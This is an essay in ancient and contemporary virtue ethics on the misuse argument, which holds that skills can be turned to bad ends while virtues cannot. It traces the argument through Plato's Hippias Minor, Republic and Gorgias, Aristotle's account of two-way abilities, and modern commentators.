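# The misuse argument: whether skills can be turned to bad ends while virtues cannot

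## Skills, virtues and the ways of misusing them

A doctor who wants to kill a patient is well placed to do it, because her medical training taught her which drugs stop a heart and at what dose. A just person cannot use her justice to harm someone in this way. If she cheats her business partner, she does so despite whatever justice she has. Philosophers have concluded from this contrast that neither justice nor any other virtue is a skill. They reason that a skill is an ability its owner can choose to use well or badly, whereas a virtue includes wanting to act well.

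The misuse argument holds that virtues are not skills, because skills, unlike virtues, can be turned to bad ends. Dougherty (2020), in *The Importance of Roles in the Skill Analogy*, finds versions of it in Aristotle and in the modern philosophers Philippa Foot and Linda Zagzebski. Their opponents hold that a person becomes skilled at being good, much as she might become skilled at building or playing an instrument.

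### What a skill is and what a virtue is

A skill is a learned ability to bring about a certain kind of result well in varying circumstances. This wording is close to Stichter's (2015) in *Practical Skills and Practical Wisdom in Virtue*, which adds that the result has to be fairly broad. Being able to speak a language is a skill, but having memorised a single phrase is not. Because a skill must also work in varying circumstances, a surgeon who could operate only on patients with textbook anatomy would have limited surgical skill. For the same reason, in *Virtue as a Skill*, a survey of the debate, Stichter doubts that tying one's shoelaces can teach us much about virtue, even though it has to be learned.

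Translators render the Greek word *techne* as "skill", "art" or "craft". The Greeks applied it to shoemaking, flute playing and medicine. Each skill has a proper end, the result it exists to produce. In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle gives health as the end of medicine, a vessel as the end of shipbuilding and victory as the end of strategy. The proper end is the standard for judging the work, so an operation goes well or badly according to what it does for the patient's health.

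A virtue is an excellence of character, such as justice or kindness, and it involves what a person wants and chooses as well as what she can do. The Greek word *arete* is wider and means excellence of any sort, so that, as Dougherty points out, a hammer can have it. Zagzebski defines a virtue as "a deep and enduring acquired excellence of a person", and requires both a characteristic motive and reliable success in achieving what the motive aims at. On her definition, a man who means well but always makes things worse is not fully kind, and neither is a man who reliably helps people for reasons that have nothing to do with them. Aristotle similarly holds that to act as a virtuous person does, someone must know what she is doing, choose the act for its own sake, and act from a firm and settled character.

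Practical wisdom, Aristotle's *phronesis*, is good judgement about what to do in order to live well overall. Stichter illustrates it with an expert tennis player who comes across a car accident on the way to a match and stops to help, knowing she will miss the match. She judges correctly that people's lives matter more than tennis, but nobody would call her a better tennis player for it. Aristotle and most of his successors think that virtue requires this kind of judgement and that ordinary skills do not.

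### Why anyone compares them

Skills and virtues are most obviously alike in how people acquire them. Aristotle observes that both come through practice: people become builders by building, and they become just by doing just acts. Eyesight differs because we have the sense before we use it. The stages of learning look alike as well. A beginner in either copies a rule or a model, and only with experience comes to see why the rule holds and when it does not apply.

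Learning a skill and learning a virtue also both seem to give people knowledge of how to act. A builder knows how to build a house, and an honest person knows how to be honest when the truth is unwelcome. Annas (1995), whose *Virtue as a Skill* did much to revive the comparison, warns against taking it to mean that virtue is an unreflective habit. On her reading, the ancients cared about the intellectual side of a skill: the skilled person grasps the principles of her field and can explain her choices. Stichter (2007) quotes her summary of the idea's appeal, that acting well is like working well.

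Moral knowledge can seem strange, and philosophers have long wondered how anyone could acquire it. Knowing how to set a bone does not raise the same puzzle. If knowing how to treat a friend fairly is the same general kind of knowledge, as the philosopher Paul Bloomfield argues, then moral knowledge is much less strange. That may be one reason why defenders of the comparison between virtues and skills do not give it up easily when someone points to a difference.

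Philosophers who compare virtues to skills have more to defend if they hold the virtue-as-skill thesis, which claims that virtues are skills, a moral group within the larger class. The weaker claim is that virtues resemble skills in instructive ways without being skills. Scholars often read Plato's early dialogues as long arguments for the thesis. In one of them, the *Gorgias*, a character teases Socrates for going on about cobblers, fullers, cooks and doctors as though the conversation were about them. The Stoics later held the thesis as well. Aristotle constantly compared virtues to skills but did not claim that they are skills.

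Stichter defends the full thesis today. Annas's position is less clear. Dougherty lists her 1995 paper as supporting the thesis and her later book *Intelligent Virtue* as supporting only a resemblance, and Tanaka (2024), in *On Virtues and Skills*, also takes her to hold that virtue is only like a skill. Stichter attributes a still weaker position to Zagzebski, that virtues are not skills but come with skills attached, which supply the know-how. A kind nurse, for instance, needs to know how to turn a patient over without hurting him.

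The misuse argument threatens only the thesis that virtues are skills. Anyone who claims just that virtues are like skills can accept the argument and still learn about virtue from builders and flute players. To refute the thesis, the argument must do more than find a feature that virtues have and chess lacks. Stichter remarks that musical performance can be a matter of skill even though not every skill involves music. By the same reasoning, virtues might be the one group of skills that nobody can misuse. This reply could be used to explain away any difference, so Stichter limits it to features that virtues have because they are concerned with morality. The reply therefore depends largely on whether immunity to misuse is such a feature.

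### Four things a bad doctor might do

"Misuse" can mean several things, which the example of one doctor can illustrate. Suppose she is a fully trained surgeon and very good at her work.

Deliberate error is failing on purpose by the skill's own standard. A surgeon who deliberately cuts an artery she knows how to avoid has operated badly, but once we know she meant to do it, the cut gives us no reason to think she cannot operate. If a trainee made the same cut because he did not know the artery was there, we would conclude that he lacked skill. Stichter's example is a chess master who throws a game, and he adds that losing without being too obvious about it may itself take a high level of skill.

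A surgeon can defend his skill by saying that an error was deliberate, but the same defence counts against a person's kindness. A man who hurts a friend with a clumsy remark may still be kind. If we learn that he chose the remark because it would hurt, we think less of his kindness than we did when we took it for an accident.

Now suppose that the same doctor uses her skill to poison a patient. She gets the dose exactly right, the symptoms look like heart failure, and the patient dies on the day the doctor planned. The murder doesn't seem to count against her skill, and if anything it demonstrates it. This is use for a bad end, in which someone exercises a skill competently in order to do wrong.

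A parallel with kindness is surprisingly hard to construct. The nearest thing is probably a swindler who notices that a widow is lonely, brings her flowers, listens to her for hours and then takes her savings. He certainly has something that kind people have. Stichter makes the point about generosity: a generous person must be able to see what others need, and there are psychopaths who see it just as well and use it to exploit them. But we would not say that the swindler used his kindness to rob her. We would say that he was never kind, and that he was good at reading people. The ability can serve the bad end, and the virtue seems unable to. (Kindness is a favourable example for the argument, it should be said. Courage is less so, since a bank robber appears to need it.)

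Suppose next that the surgeon operates well, but only for money. We can judge whether she is an expert without knowing her motive, because wanting to get rich doesn't change what she can do in the operating theatre. But a nephew who cheerfully visits his sick aunt every Sunday for years because he hopes to inherit from her is not being kind, even if she enjoys the visits. He fails Aristotle's requirement that a person choose the act for its own sake. "Misuse" is a loose word for either case, since the patient gets well and the aunt gets company, but critics of the thesis draw the same conclusion from these motives as from the poisoning case.

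Finally, a doctor on duty may leave an emergency patient untreated because she does not feel like working. She still has her skill. The philosopher Gary Watson, whom Stichter quotes, writes, "Not trying can be a failure of virtue but not of skill." Someone who lets the phone ring because he cannot be bothered with a friend in distress shows a lack of kindness by doing so. The doctor could remove any doubt about her ability by operating superbly the next day, but a great show of concern the next day would not remove the friend's doubt about his kindness.

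Psychologists who study ageing experts report that maintaining a skill takes as much effort as acquiring it did, so the idle doctor would eventually lose hers if she didn't keep it up. But the contrast between skill and virtue requires only that she could have operated on the day she turned the patient away.

Many people will feel that a doctor who treats patients only for money, or does not treat them at all, is a bad doctor, however skilled. Stichter and Dougherty both base replies on that feeling. Birondo, in *Aristotle and Expertise*, goes further and counts half-hearted or mercenary work against a person's expertise itself.

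### Why the botched operation and the poisoning differ

An experienced colleague who knew nothing of the doctor's motives would call the cut in the botched operation an error. If he saw only how she chose the drug for the poisoning, calculated the dose and timed it, he might find nothing to correct. He would object as soon as he learned what the drug was for, and if he judged the poisoning against health, the proper end of medicine, he would call it a complete failure. But that judgement is about the purpose the technique served, whereas the botched operation also fails medicine's standards of technique.

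This leaves room for doubt about which skill the poisoner is exercising. She may be misusing medicine, or she may be exercising a separate skill, poisoning, which borrows most of its knowledge from medicine but has death as its proper end. Some skills clearly do have harmful ends. Stichter accepts that a person could become an expert torturer, and Birondo accepts that the hitmen of the drug cartels could show genuine expertise. A torturer who tortures well is doing something terrible, but he is not misusing the skill of torture. The poisoning doctor is a more awkward case because the skill she learned was for healing. The botched operation is clearly an exercise of surgery, because it counts as botched only by the standard of surgery.

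Deliberate error and use for a bad end can each occur without the other. A chess master who plays badly so that a child can win makes deliberate errors but does nothing wrong. The poisoner does something very wrong without making any error of technique. The two can also coincide, as when the surgeon cuts the artery to kill the patient and make the death look like an accident. The cut is then bad surgery but an effective way to murder the patient.

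Voluntary mistakes and bad ends are easy to confuse when they occur together, and later arguments often confuse them. Stichter's chess master deliberately makes a bad move to lose a game for the sake of illegal betting, and so also takes part in a fraud. Stichter classes this as "intentionally acting wrongly" and compares it to intentional cruelty, although the move is wrong as chess and the cruelty is morally wrong. Birondo's summary of the difficult cases repeats both the betting example and the phrase. Dougherty is more careful, listing voluntary mistakes and bad ends separately among seven common objections to the comparison between skills and virtues.

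Whether a skill or virtue can serve a bad end is a separate question from whether deliberately acting badly counts against having it. Suppose health belongs to medicine so closely that a poisoner is not practising medicine at all. Then the poisoning is not an example of medicine serving a bad end. But a surgeon who botches an operation on purpose is still as skilled as before, whereas someone who is unkind on purpose gives us a reason to doubt their kindness. Or suppose the bank robber really is brave. Then at least one virtue can serve a bad end, and to that extent it looks more like a skill. But a soldier who deliberately runs away when he ought to stay still gives us a reason to doubt his courage, and saying that he did it on purpose does not help him.

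## Plato on the person who does wrong on purpose

A soldier who runs away cannot defend his courage by saying that he ran on purpose. But in Plato's *Hippias Minor* (363–376, trans. Harold North Fowler, 1926), Socrates argues that this should be a good defence if virtues work as skills do. He concludes that whoever does injustice willingly is the good man, then admits that he cannot accept this. A few nineteenth-century scholars thought the dialogue unworthy of Plato and denied that he wrote it, but nearly everyone now accepts it as his because Aristotle discusses it.

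### The expert liar

Hippias is a sophist, a travelling teacher who charges fees for instruction in public speaking and other subjects, and he claims to be good at almost everything. Socrates recalls that Hippias once went to Olympia in a cloak, ring and sandals he had made himself. Hippias has just lectured on Homer, and Socrates asks him whether Achilles or Odysseus is the better man. Hippias prefers Achilles, whom he considers truthful, to Odysseus, whom he calls wily, meaning false. He agrees that false men are capable and know what they are doing, since it takes intelligence to deceive anyone.

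Socrates says that a person has a power if he does what he wishes when he wishes, leaving aside illness and similar obstacles. He applies this to arithmetic, one of Hippias's subjects. If someone asked for three times seven hundred, Hippias could give the right answer faster than anyone. He could also give a wrong answer more dependably than anyone, because a man who knew no arithmetic and wanted to lie might give the right answer, 2,100, by accident. So the person most able to speak falsely about sums is also the person most able to speak truly about them. The same holds for geometry and astronomy. Socrates challenges Hippias to name any field in which the truthful man and the false man are different people, and Hippias can't.

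Most of us call a man a liar because he lies, and many people who could lie about their sums never do. J. J. Mulhern complained that Socrates treats a word for how someone typically behaves as a word for what he is able to do. Weiss (1981), in *Ο Αγαθός As Ό Δυνατός in the Hippias Minor* (the Greek means "the good man as the able man"), replies that Hippias has already agreed to use "false" to mean skilled at speaking falsely, so Socrates has not tricked him. If she is right, the result is true but fairly modest, and it leaves open which of Homer's heroes actually lies.

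Socrates nonetheless treats the two heroes as alike. Achilles tells Odysseus that he will sail home at dawn, and then tells Ajax something that implies he will stay. Hippias objects that Achilles spoke falsely without meaning to, whereas Odysseus lies on purpose. Socrates replies that Odysseus is then the better man. Hippias is appalled, since the laws punish deliberate wrongs more severely than accidental ones and people forgive accidents more readily. Socrates admits that he sometimes thinks so too, but says their earlier argument has made willing wrongdoers seem better to him for now. When Hippias complains that Socrates always causes confusion, Socrates answers that he does not do it willingly, because then he would be wise and clever.

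### From runners to justice

Socrates starts again with runners. The runner who runs slowly on purpose is better than the one who cannot help it, and so is the wrestler who lets his opponent throw him. The same goes for a voice that sings out of tune and feet that limp. An archer who misses on purpose has a better mind for archery than one who misses because he must, and a doctor who harms his patients' bodies on purpose has a better mind for medicine. Hippias agrees each time. When Socrates asks whether our own minds are also better if they do wrong willingly, he refuses, and Socrates tries another route, by way of justice (375d–376b). With the result about skills as its first premise, the argument runs roughly as follows:

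1. In every skill, whoever fails willingly is better at it than whoever fails unwillingly.
2. Justice is a power of the soul, or knowledge, or both.
3. So the soul with more power and knowledge is more just, and it is the better soul.
4. This soul is more able to do both good acts and disgraceful ones, and when it does disgraceful ones it does them willingly, through its power and skill.
5. To act unjustly is to do bad acts.
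6. So the better soul, if it acts unjustly, will do so willingly, and the worse soul will do so unwillingly.
7. The good man is the one with a good soul.
8. So the man who willingly does unjust acts, if there is such a man, is the good man.

Premise 1 is true of a runner who could have run fast. It is less clearly true of everyone who fails on purpose, because a beginner at chess can also lose on purpose, and a man who knows no arithmetic can usually give a wrong answer if he tries. Weiss draws the distinction Socrates needs, which is that anyone can lie but only a skilled person can lie whenever he wishes. A deliberate failure therefore does not prove that a person has any skill.

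Socrates also moves from one kind of example to another without comment. A runner who runs slowly on purpose need not wrong anybody. A doctor who harms his patients' bodies certainly wrongs them, whether by botching the treatment or by poisoning them expertly. Socrates has already persuaded Hippias to call slow running bad and disgraceful, so that when he reaches injustice he can use the same words for something much worse.

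Hippias accepts premise 2 immediately, though Socrates gives him no reason to, and the historian W. K. C. Guthrie wondered why he does. If virtue involves what a person wants, power and knowledge may both be necessary for justice but not sufficient. Aristotle denies the premise, holding that justice is a state of character, which produces one kind of action and not its opposite. Someone who accepts premise 2 can still doubt premise 3, since only the right sort of knowledge makes a person more just, and Hippias's knowledge of arithmetic does not.

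Premise 4 extends to justice what Socrates found about skills, that the person best able to succeed is also best able to fail. But this comes close to assuming what is in dispute. Someone could agree that justice is knowledge and still say that it is an unusual kind, which never equips a person to act unjustly.

The claim in step 6 about the worse soul looks even weaker. Socrates needs all the wrongs of bad people to be unwilling, and so far his only ground for this is that bad runners and bad archers cannot help failing. But a thief could leave the purse where it is. If he takes it on purpose, without any special grasp of justice, then he does wrong willingly and is not a good man, so the conclusion is false.

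Few people would dispute premise 5, that unjust acts are bad acts, but several scholars think that "good" changes its meaning by premise 7, from being good at something to being morally good. Weiss disagrees, because Socrates has told us that what the good man is good at is justice. On her reading, Socrates ranks the person who does wrong willingly but not the deed, so it does not follow that doing wrong willingly is better than doing it by accident. This defends the logic, but it means that a man who is able to be just counts as good even if he seldom chooses to be.

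### The just man as a thief

Plato returns to the problem in the first book of the *Republic* (333e–334b). Polemarchus, defending a saying of the poet Simonides, claims that justice is the skill of helping friends and harming enemies. Socrates asks when we need this skill in peacetime, and Polemarchus eventually answers that we need it when we want to leave money with someone for safekeeping. Socrates then observes that the boxer who is best at landing a blow is also best at guarding against one, and that whoever knows how to protect people from a disease is best at giving it to them unnoticed. Likewise, someone who is good at guarding a thing must be good at stealing it, so if the just man is good at guarding money, he is also good at stealing it. Socrates concludes that the just man is a kind of thief. He suggests that Polemarchus learned this from Homer, who admired Odysseus's grandfather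 Autolycus for his thefts and false oaths. Polemarchus says that he no longer knows what he meant.

Weiss notes how closely this resembles the paradox that Hippias faces, but the kind of misuse differs. A slow runner runs badly, whereas the guard who turns thief competently uses what he knows about locks and hiding places for a bad end. He is more like the doctor who poisons expertly.

He also makes the weakness in Polemarchus's account easier to see. If all we wanted was to keep money safe, we might well choose a man with a strong safe over an honest man with a drawer. What we want from the honest man is that he will give it back, and he needs hardly any skill for that. Socrates does not draw this moral. A page later he is using skills for the opposite purpose, asking whether a musician can make people unmusical by means of music, and inferring that just people cannot make others unjust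 by means of justice. (A malicious music teacher could surely ruin a pupil's ear. Polemarchus doesn't think of him.)

### Whether Socrates believes it

Theodor Gomperz, another historian of Greek philosophy, read the argument with Hippias as a reductio ad absurdum, which refutes an assumption by deducing something unacceptable from it. On his view, the assumption is that knowledge is all there is to action, which leaves out the choice of ends. If that is right, Plato was already using a version of the misuse argument against the comparison between justice and skill. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Plato's Shorter Ethical Works* similarly argues that the awkward conclusion follows from what Hippias believes and not from what Socrates says in other dialogues. There, for instance, Socrates doubts that anyone can teach virtue, although skills can be taught.

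This reading explains why Socrates dislikes his own conclusion. If the argument is valid and the conclusion false, a premise must be false, and the obvious candidate is the claim that justice is a power or knowledge. But Hannan (2021), in *The Socratic Paradoxes and Plato's Epistemology*, points out that Socrates himself proposes this claim, whereas Plato would more naturally have given it to Hippias if he had wanted to refute it. She adds that Socrates's conclusion is not impossible, because he says only that the willing wrongdoer would be the good man "if there be such a man", and there may be none.

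Many scholars think the "if" clause is a hint that nobody does wrong willingly, as Socrates maintains in other dialogues. He thinks everyone wants what is good for them, and that wrongdoing damages the wrongdoer's soul, which matters more than his body or his money. Anyone who does wrong is therefore getting something he doesn't want, and must be making a mistake. In the *Protagoras* Socrates attacks the usual explanation of bad behaviour, that people know better but give in to pleasure. He says a pleasure close at hand looks bigger than it is, and people who give in to it lack the knowledge to measure it properly. The claim that nobody does wrong willingly also appears in the *Laws*, one of Plato's last works.

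A runner can have a good reason to lose a race, such as sparing an injured leg, but if injustice never serves a person's own interests, nobody has a good reason to be unjust. Jones and Sharma, whose reading Hannan discusses, think that Socrates accepts his conclusion because he holds that nobody can advance his own interests unjustly, so an expert in justice will only ever act justly. Stefou's *Does the Good Man Do Injustice Voluntarily?* reaches a similar result from the definition of power as doing what one wishes when one wishes. The just man refuses to do injustice because knowing what helps or harms the soul makes him want only the good.

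Anyone who holds that virtues are skills could use this reply and say that justice is a skill its owners never have reason to misuse. But the reply depends on the Socratic claim. Many people believe that a successful swindler can be better off for swindling, and that someone can know an act is wrong and do it anyway. If either belief is true, the reply fails as it stands.

There is also some doubt about whether Socrates already believes that no one does wrong willingly when he talks to Hippias. At his trial in the *Apology* he argues that if he corrupts the young, he does so unwillingly, and that the law prescribes private instruction for such people, not a trial. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites the passage as evidence that he holds the belief. Hannan reads it the other way, since it suggests that the courts exist for people who do wrong willingly. In the *Crito* Socrates asks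 whether we must never do wrong willingly, and she thinks that forbidding it would be pointless if it were impossible. The *Apology* is weaker evidence than the *Crito*, because a man defending himself in court may well borrow his accusers' assumptions.

On Hannan's own reading, Socrates is still working towards the claim. She takes him at his word when he says that he wavers, and thinks he finds some truth in what Hippias says as well as in his own argument. Both men accept that in many fields the better practitioner is the one who fails on purpose, that justice is a power or knowledge, and that we should go easier on people whose injustice is unwilling. These beliefs conflict only when Socrates extends the point about practitioners to justice, and the conflict disappears if nobody is ever willingly unjust.

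Hannan still has to explain why we blame some unjust people more than others. She imagines a woman who leaves a restaurant without paying. If the woman thinks she has paid, she is ignorant of a fact. If she knows she hasn't, then on the Socratic view she is ignorant of what justice requires, and Hannan suggests we treat her more harshly because this is a worse kind of ignorance.

Hannan argues that being a power cannot be what sets justice apart from running and arithmetic, because the power to tell the truth is also the power to lie. That leaves knowledge, which would have to be stronger than a doctor's. She takes Plato's choice of words as a sign that he was looking for such knowledge. Socrates asks whether justice is a power or *episteme* (knowledge), but he describes the soul that does wrong willingly in terms of power and *techne* (skill).

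The evidence from vocabulary is weak. Weiss had argued that Socrates uses the two words interchangeably in this dialogue, and he does apply the word for knowledge to Hippias's handicrafts. Hannan has better support in the *Protagoras*, where Socrates says that pleasure and fear cannot overpower a person's knowledge of good and bad. Even there, it is doubtful that knowledge alone prevents misuse. Someone expert at measuring goods and evils could still give other people false measurements, just as Hippias could give a false answer to his sum. The expert would not cheat himself, but that is because he wants the larger good.

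*Being Good at Being Bad* (2022), a chapter on the dialogue in a collection edited by David Ebrey and Richard Kraut, argues that Socrates means what he says. He holds that in any activity that can go well or badly, including justice, people who break the rules on purpose are better at it than people who break them by accident. On this reading, Socrates puts the power to act well, rather than its use, at the center of ethics. This takes the text at face value, but it makes virtue much more like a skill than most people find believable. It implies, for example, that a man who could comfort his friend but ignores the friend's call is no less kind for it.

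### Gorgias and his pupils

In the *Gorgias* (456c–460c), Socrates talks to Gorgias, a famous teacher of rhetoric, the skill of persuading people by speaking. Gorgias boasts that he has persuaded patients to accept treatment when their doctors could not. He then says a speaker should use this power as a boxer should use his. If a man trains at a wrestling school and then beats up his father, nobody should hate his trainers or drive them out of the city, because they taught him to fight in self-defence. Likewise, if a pupil uses rhetoric to do wrong, people should blame the pupil, not the teacher.

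Gorgias is describing the use of a skill for a bad end, and he assumes that the skill is not to blame for what its owner does with it. Socrates asks whether a pupil must already know what is just and unjust when he arrives. Gorgias replies that if he doesn't, he will learn that too. Socrates argues that someone who has learned carpentry is a carpenter and someone who has learned music is a musician, so someone who has learned what is just must be just. He adds that a just man acts justly and never wants to do wrong, so Gorgias's pupils will never misuse rhetoric. This contradicts Gorgias's earlier explanation of whom to blame when they do.

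With Hippias, Socrates compared justice to skills and concluded that the just man is the one who can do wrong willingly. With Gorgias, he uses the same comparison to conclude that the just man will never want to do wrong. The example of carpentry does not really support this, because someone who has learned to build may still build a bad house on purpose. To get from knowing what is just to never wanting to be unjust, Socrates needs the claim that nobody does wrong willingly, which he has not yet argued for in this conversation.

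Gorgias's pupil Polus then interrupts to complain that his teacher promised to teach justice only because he was ashamed to say that he didn't. Polus has a point, since Gorgias could have kept his defence of the boxing trainer if he had admitted that a person can learn rhetoric without learning justice.

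## Aristotle on abilities that work both ways

Plato's Socrates sometimes treats a skill as something its owner can use for good or bad ends, and sometimes as something that determines how its owner will behave. Plato's student Aristotle thinks that people can use skills for either end, but that virtues determine how people behave. His theory of abilities is meant to explain the difference.

### Fire and medicine

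In the *Metaphysics* (Theta 2, 1046a36–b24), Aristotle uses a broad notion of ability (*dunamis* in Greek) as a source of change in something else, such as fire's ability to heat wood or a doctor's ability to heal a patient. Some abilities belong to lifeless things, and others, including all skills, belong to the reasoning part of the soul. A hot thing can only heat, but medicine is a two-way ability, because it equips a doctor to produce either health or its opposite, disease.

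Aristotle thinks a doctor's ability works both ways because it consists in an account (*logos*) of what health is, and she can understand from the same account what it is to lack health. Ancient doctors generally took health to be a correct balance of elements in the body. Campbell (2026), in *Rational Powers and Knowledge of Counterparts in Aristotle*, illustrates the point with an ancient commentator's version of this view, in which health is the due measure of hot and wet elements. Anyone who knows this also knows that disease is a lack of due measure in the same elements.

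Elsewhere in the *Metaphysics* (Zeta 7), Aristotle describes how a doctor gets from such an account to a treatment. If the patient is to be healthy, his body must be in an even state, which requires warmth, and the doctor can warm him straight away. Grgić (2020), in *Aristotle's Rational Powers and the Explanation of Action*, explains that the treatment then goes through the same steps in reverse order, until the patient is well. A doctor who wants her patient dead can start from the same account, work out what keeps his body in its even state, and take it away, without needing a second body of knowledge.

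Nawar (2021), in *Dynamic Modalities and Teleological Agency*, finds hints in Plato of a more practical reason why one skill should cover both results. If health depends on the right temperature, a doctor must be able to warm patients who are too cold and cool patients who are too hot. But anyone who can both warm and cool a body can also move it away from the right temperature. This reasoning suits medicine better than arithmetic, and Nawar grants that Plato does not develop it in much detail.

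### Health first, disease second

Aristotle says that medical knowledge concerns health in its own right and disease only "in a sense, accidentally", because we explain disease by denying or removing something. We can say what disease is by saying what health is and adding that it is missing, but we can't do it the other way round. Campbell explains that a body can fall out of balance in countless ways, which have only the lack of balance in common. So on his reading, health would still come first even if people had not developed medicine in order to heal, although they presumably did.

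Modern medicine fits this less neatly, since we define tuberculosis by the bacterium that causes it rather than by what the patient lacks. But we count it as a disease because it damages lungs that would otherwise work, so some reference to health remains.

Scholars disagree about what the order implies for a doctor who does harm. Grgić infers that when she deliberately prescribes the wrong drug or leaves a patient untreated, she is not acting as a doctor. He relies on Aristotle's view that nobody deliberates about ends. A doctor asks how to heal, not whether to, so she must decide not to heal in some other capacity, perhaps as the patient's heir or enemy. He concludes that skills are only loosely two-way, since a doctor can cause disease because she can cause health. Frost, also writing in 2026, thinks Aristotle's theory of two-way abilities is the best anyone has offered, because it treats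 neither of the opposite results as accidental to the ability.

The disagreement matters less to the misuse argument than it might seem, because the argument needs only that the doctor can use her knowledge of health to do harm. Grgić accepts that this knowledge enables her to cause disease. The argument can leave open whether she is practising medicine when she does. Aristotle's ordering also concerns which of health and disease we have to define first, not which is morally better. Someone could accept that disease is derivative and still try to cause it.

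### What decides between healing and harming

In Theta 5 (1048a5–13) Aristotle argues that skills cannot go into action by themselves, the way a fire burns the dry wood next to it if nothing gets in the way. A doctor's medical ability can produce both health and illness. If it went into action whenever she was beside a patient and nothing prevented her from acting, it would make the patient healthy and ill at the same time, which is impossible. Something else must therefore determine the result, and Aristotle says that it is desire or choice. The doctor will bring about whichever result she decisively wants.

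Aristotle makes a similar point in *On the Soul* when he says that people who know medicine do not always use it to heal, because something other than knowledge controls whether they act on it. His point applies to the doctor who leaves an emergency patient untreated because she does not feel like working.

Most scholars regard healing and harming as the two exercises of medical ability. Campbell thinks its only exercise is knowing, or having in mind what health or disease is. On his reading, the doctor works out from this how to get what she wants, and her desire then moves her to act. He finds support in the translator W. D. Ross, who observed that the same account may go with a desire to cure in one case and a desire to kill in another, which explains the different results. On both readings, a person can master medicine completely and still be ready to use it to heal or to harm.

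Aristotle uses "opposites" in more than one sense. He says that the ability to build a house is also the ability to demolish one. Grgić points out that this cannot be what he means in Theta 5, since a builder with a heap of loose bricks has nothing to demolish, so nobody could worry that he would build and demolish at once. The opposite must be something the builder could do with those bricks, presumably building the house badly on purpose. In medicine, however, the opposite of health is disease, and a doctor can cause disease by botching an operation or by poisoning someone expertly. Nawar finds the same two senses of "opposite" in the *Hippias Minor*, where it sometimes means doing an activity badly and sometimes bringing about the contrary product.

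### States that work one way

Aristotle discusses justice in the fifth book of the *Nicomachean Ethics*. He says that everyone uses "justice" for a state of character that inclines people towards just acts, so that they perform such acts and wish for what is just. He then contrasts states with abilities (1129a11–17). The same ability or science relates to contrary things, but a state that is one of two contraries does not produce the contrary results. Health, for example, makes us walk as a healthy person would and does not make us limp.

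A doctor can bring about either health or disease, but health itself, as a state of the body, works in only one direction. So do disease and injustice, since a miser's meanness never makes him generous. Virtues are therefore not the only states that work in one direction, and an argument that relied on this feature alone would equally prove that vices are not skills.

The word "state" does little to distinguish virtues from skills, since, as Grgić notes, Aristotle also calls virtue an ability in the *Eudemian Ethics*. Grgić thinks the decisive difference lies in how people exercise them. Exercising a skill involves a body of knowledge and a separate desire that puts it to work. He finds no such division in virtue. His example is a person who raises her arm to greet someone out of friendliness. Her friendliness accounts for both the aim and the gesture, without a separate desire putting social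 know-how to work.

Aristotle discusses the agent's wishes and choices at more length in Book II (1105a22–b5), where he asks how people can become just by doing just acts if only a just person can do them. He replies that even in grammar, someone may produce a correct sentence by luck or because another person told him what to write. He adds that skills and virtues differ anyway. He thinks the products of a skill have their goodness in themselves, so it is enough for them to turn out a certain way. With virtue, the agent's knowledge, his reason for choosing the act and his settled character matter as well. Only knowledge counts towards having a skill, but for having a virtue it counts for little and the other two count for everything.

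On the usual reading, Aristotle holds that acting virtuously takes more than acting skilfully. Echeñique (2018), in *Another Dissimilarity between Moral Virtue and Skills*, thinks the contrast is sharper and concerns what makes the result good. A faultless English sentence is no less faultless if an ape produced it by hitting typewriter keys at random. But suppose a man gives his creditor an envelope that he thinks contains a love letter, and it actually contains the money he owes. The outcome is just in the sense that the creditor has his money back, but the man has not done anything as good as repaying a debt. On either reading, a builder's greed does not make his house any worse, whereas a gift loses some or all of its goodness if the giver only wants a favour in return.

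### Willing error and harmful use

If what a person wants is part of her virtue but not of her skill, then deliberate error should count against the virtue and not the skill. Aristotle makes this point in Book VI (1140b21–25), where he writes that in a skill "he who errs willingly is preferable", but that the reverse is true of practical wisdom, as it is of the virtues. He concludes that practical wisdom is a virtue and not a skill. A doctor who makes a mistake on purpose does so because of what she wants, and her knowledge is as good as before. Someone who is unjust on purpose also acts because of what she wants, but wanting the right things was supposed to be part of her justice.

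Aristotle also replies directly to the *Hippias Minor* elsewhere in the *Metaphysics* (Delta 29). Socrates had said that someone who limps on purpose is better than someone who cannot help it. Aristotle answers that the first person is only imitating a limp. If he actually made himself lame on purpose, he would presumably be worse, and Aristotle thinks the same is true of character. Someone who chooses to cheat his friends really is a cheat, whereas a fast runner who loses a race on purpose is still fast.

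In the *Rhetoric* (I.1, 1355b2–7) Aristotle, like Gorgias, defends the study of public speaking against the objection that it can be used for bad ends. He admits that an unjust speaker can do great harm, but says that this objection applies to every good thing except virtue, and most of all to the most useful things, such as strength, health, wealth and generalship. People do the greatest good by using these rightly and the greatest harm by using them wrongly. He gives no argument for making virtue an exception.

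Only one of his four examples, generalship, is a skill, so the passage separates virtue from nearly every other good thing, not from skills in particular. Another of the examples is health, which he used in the *Nicomachean Ethics* as an example of a state that produces only one kind of result. Here he says people can misuse it. Both claims are true, because a state that produces only one kind of result can still serve a bad end. A burglar in good health, for example, walks as healthy people do and uses his health to climb through windows.

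A skill can also serve a bad end while producing the result it exists to produce. Imagine a doctor who revives a prisoner so that his torturers can continue. She has restored him, as medicine is supposed to do, and put her skill to a terrible use without causing disease, the opposite result. Two-way abilities are therefore not the same thing as abilities people can misuse. Medical knowledge did not determine what either the reviving doctor or the poisoner wanted to do with it. Being healthy does not make anyone wish for anything in particular either, whereas being just does, if Aristotle's definition is right.

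### The argument step by step

Aristotle never sets out the misuse argument in one place, but his remarks support something like this:

1. To have a skill is to know how to bring about a certain result, and this knowledge can also guide its owner in bringing about the opposite.
2. The knowledge does not settle which of the two results she will aim at, or what she will want it for.
3. Her desires and choices settle this, and they are not part of the skill.
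4. So no skill settles what its owner will aim at.
5. To have a virtue is, in part, to wish for acts of a certain kind and to choose them for their own sake.
6. So a virtue does settle, within its own area, what its owner will aim at.
7. So no virtue is a skill.

Premise 1 fits medicine better than plumbing. Stichter describes an ancient dispute in which Plato held that a real skill requires a grasp of general principles, while the rhetoric teacher Isocrates put more weight on talent and practice. Stichter thinks Aristotle sided with Isocrates, but in Theta 2 Aristotle sounds closer to Plato, since he explains two-way abilities by the account the expert has. A plumber who learned by watching an older colleague may have no account of what makes a joint sound, and so no account to tell him how to make an unsound one, but he can still leave a leak on purpose. This objection need not defeat the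 argument, because premises 2 and 3 could be true of the plumber even if Aristotle's explanation of them is not.

Premise 3 is more open to dispute. Anyone who agrees with Birondo that half-hearted work counts against a person's expertise already holds that some of what she wants is part of her skill. Aristotle's argument does not rule this out. He argues that because no one can heal and harm at once, something other than knowledge must determine which of the two a person does. It follows that this other factor is not part of the skill only if we also assume that a skill is only knowledge.

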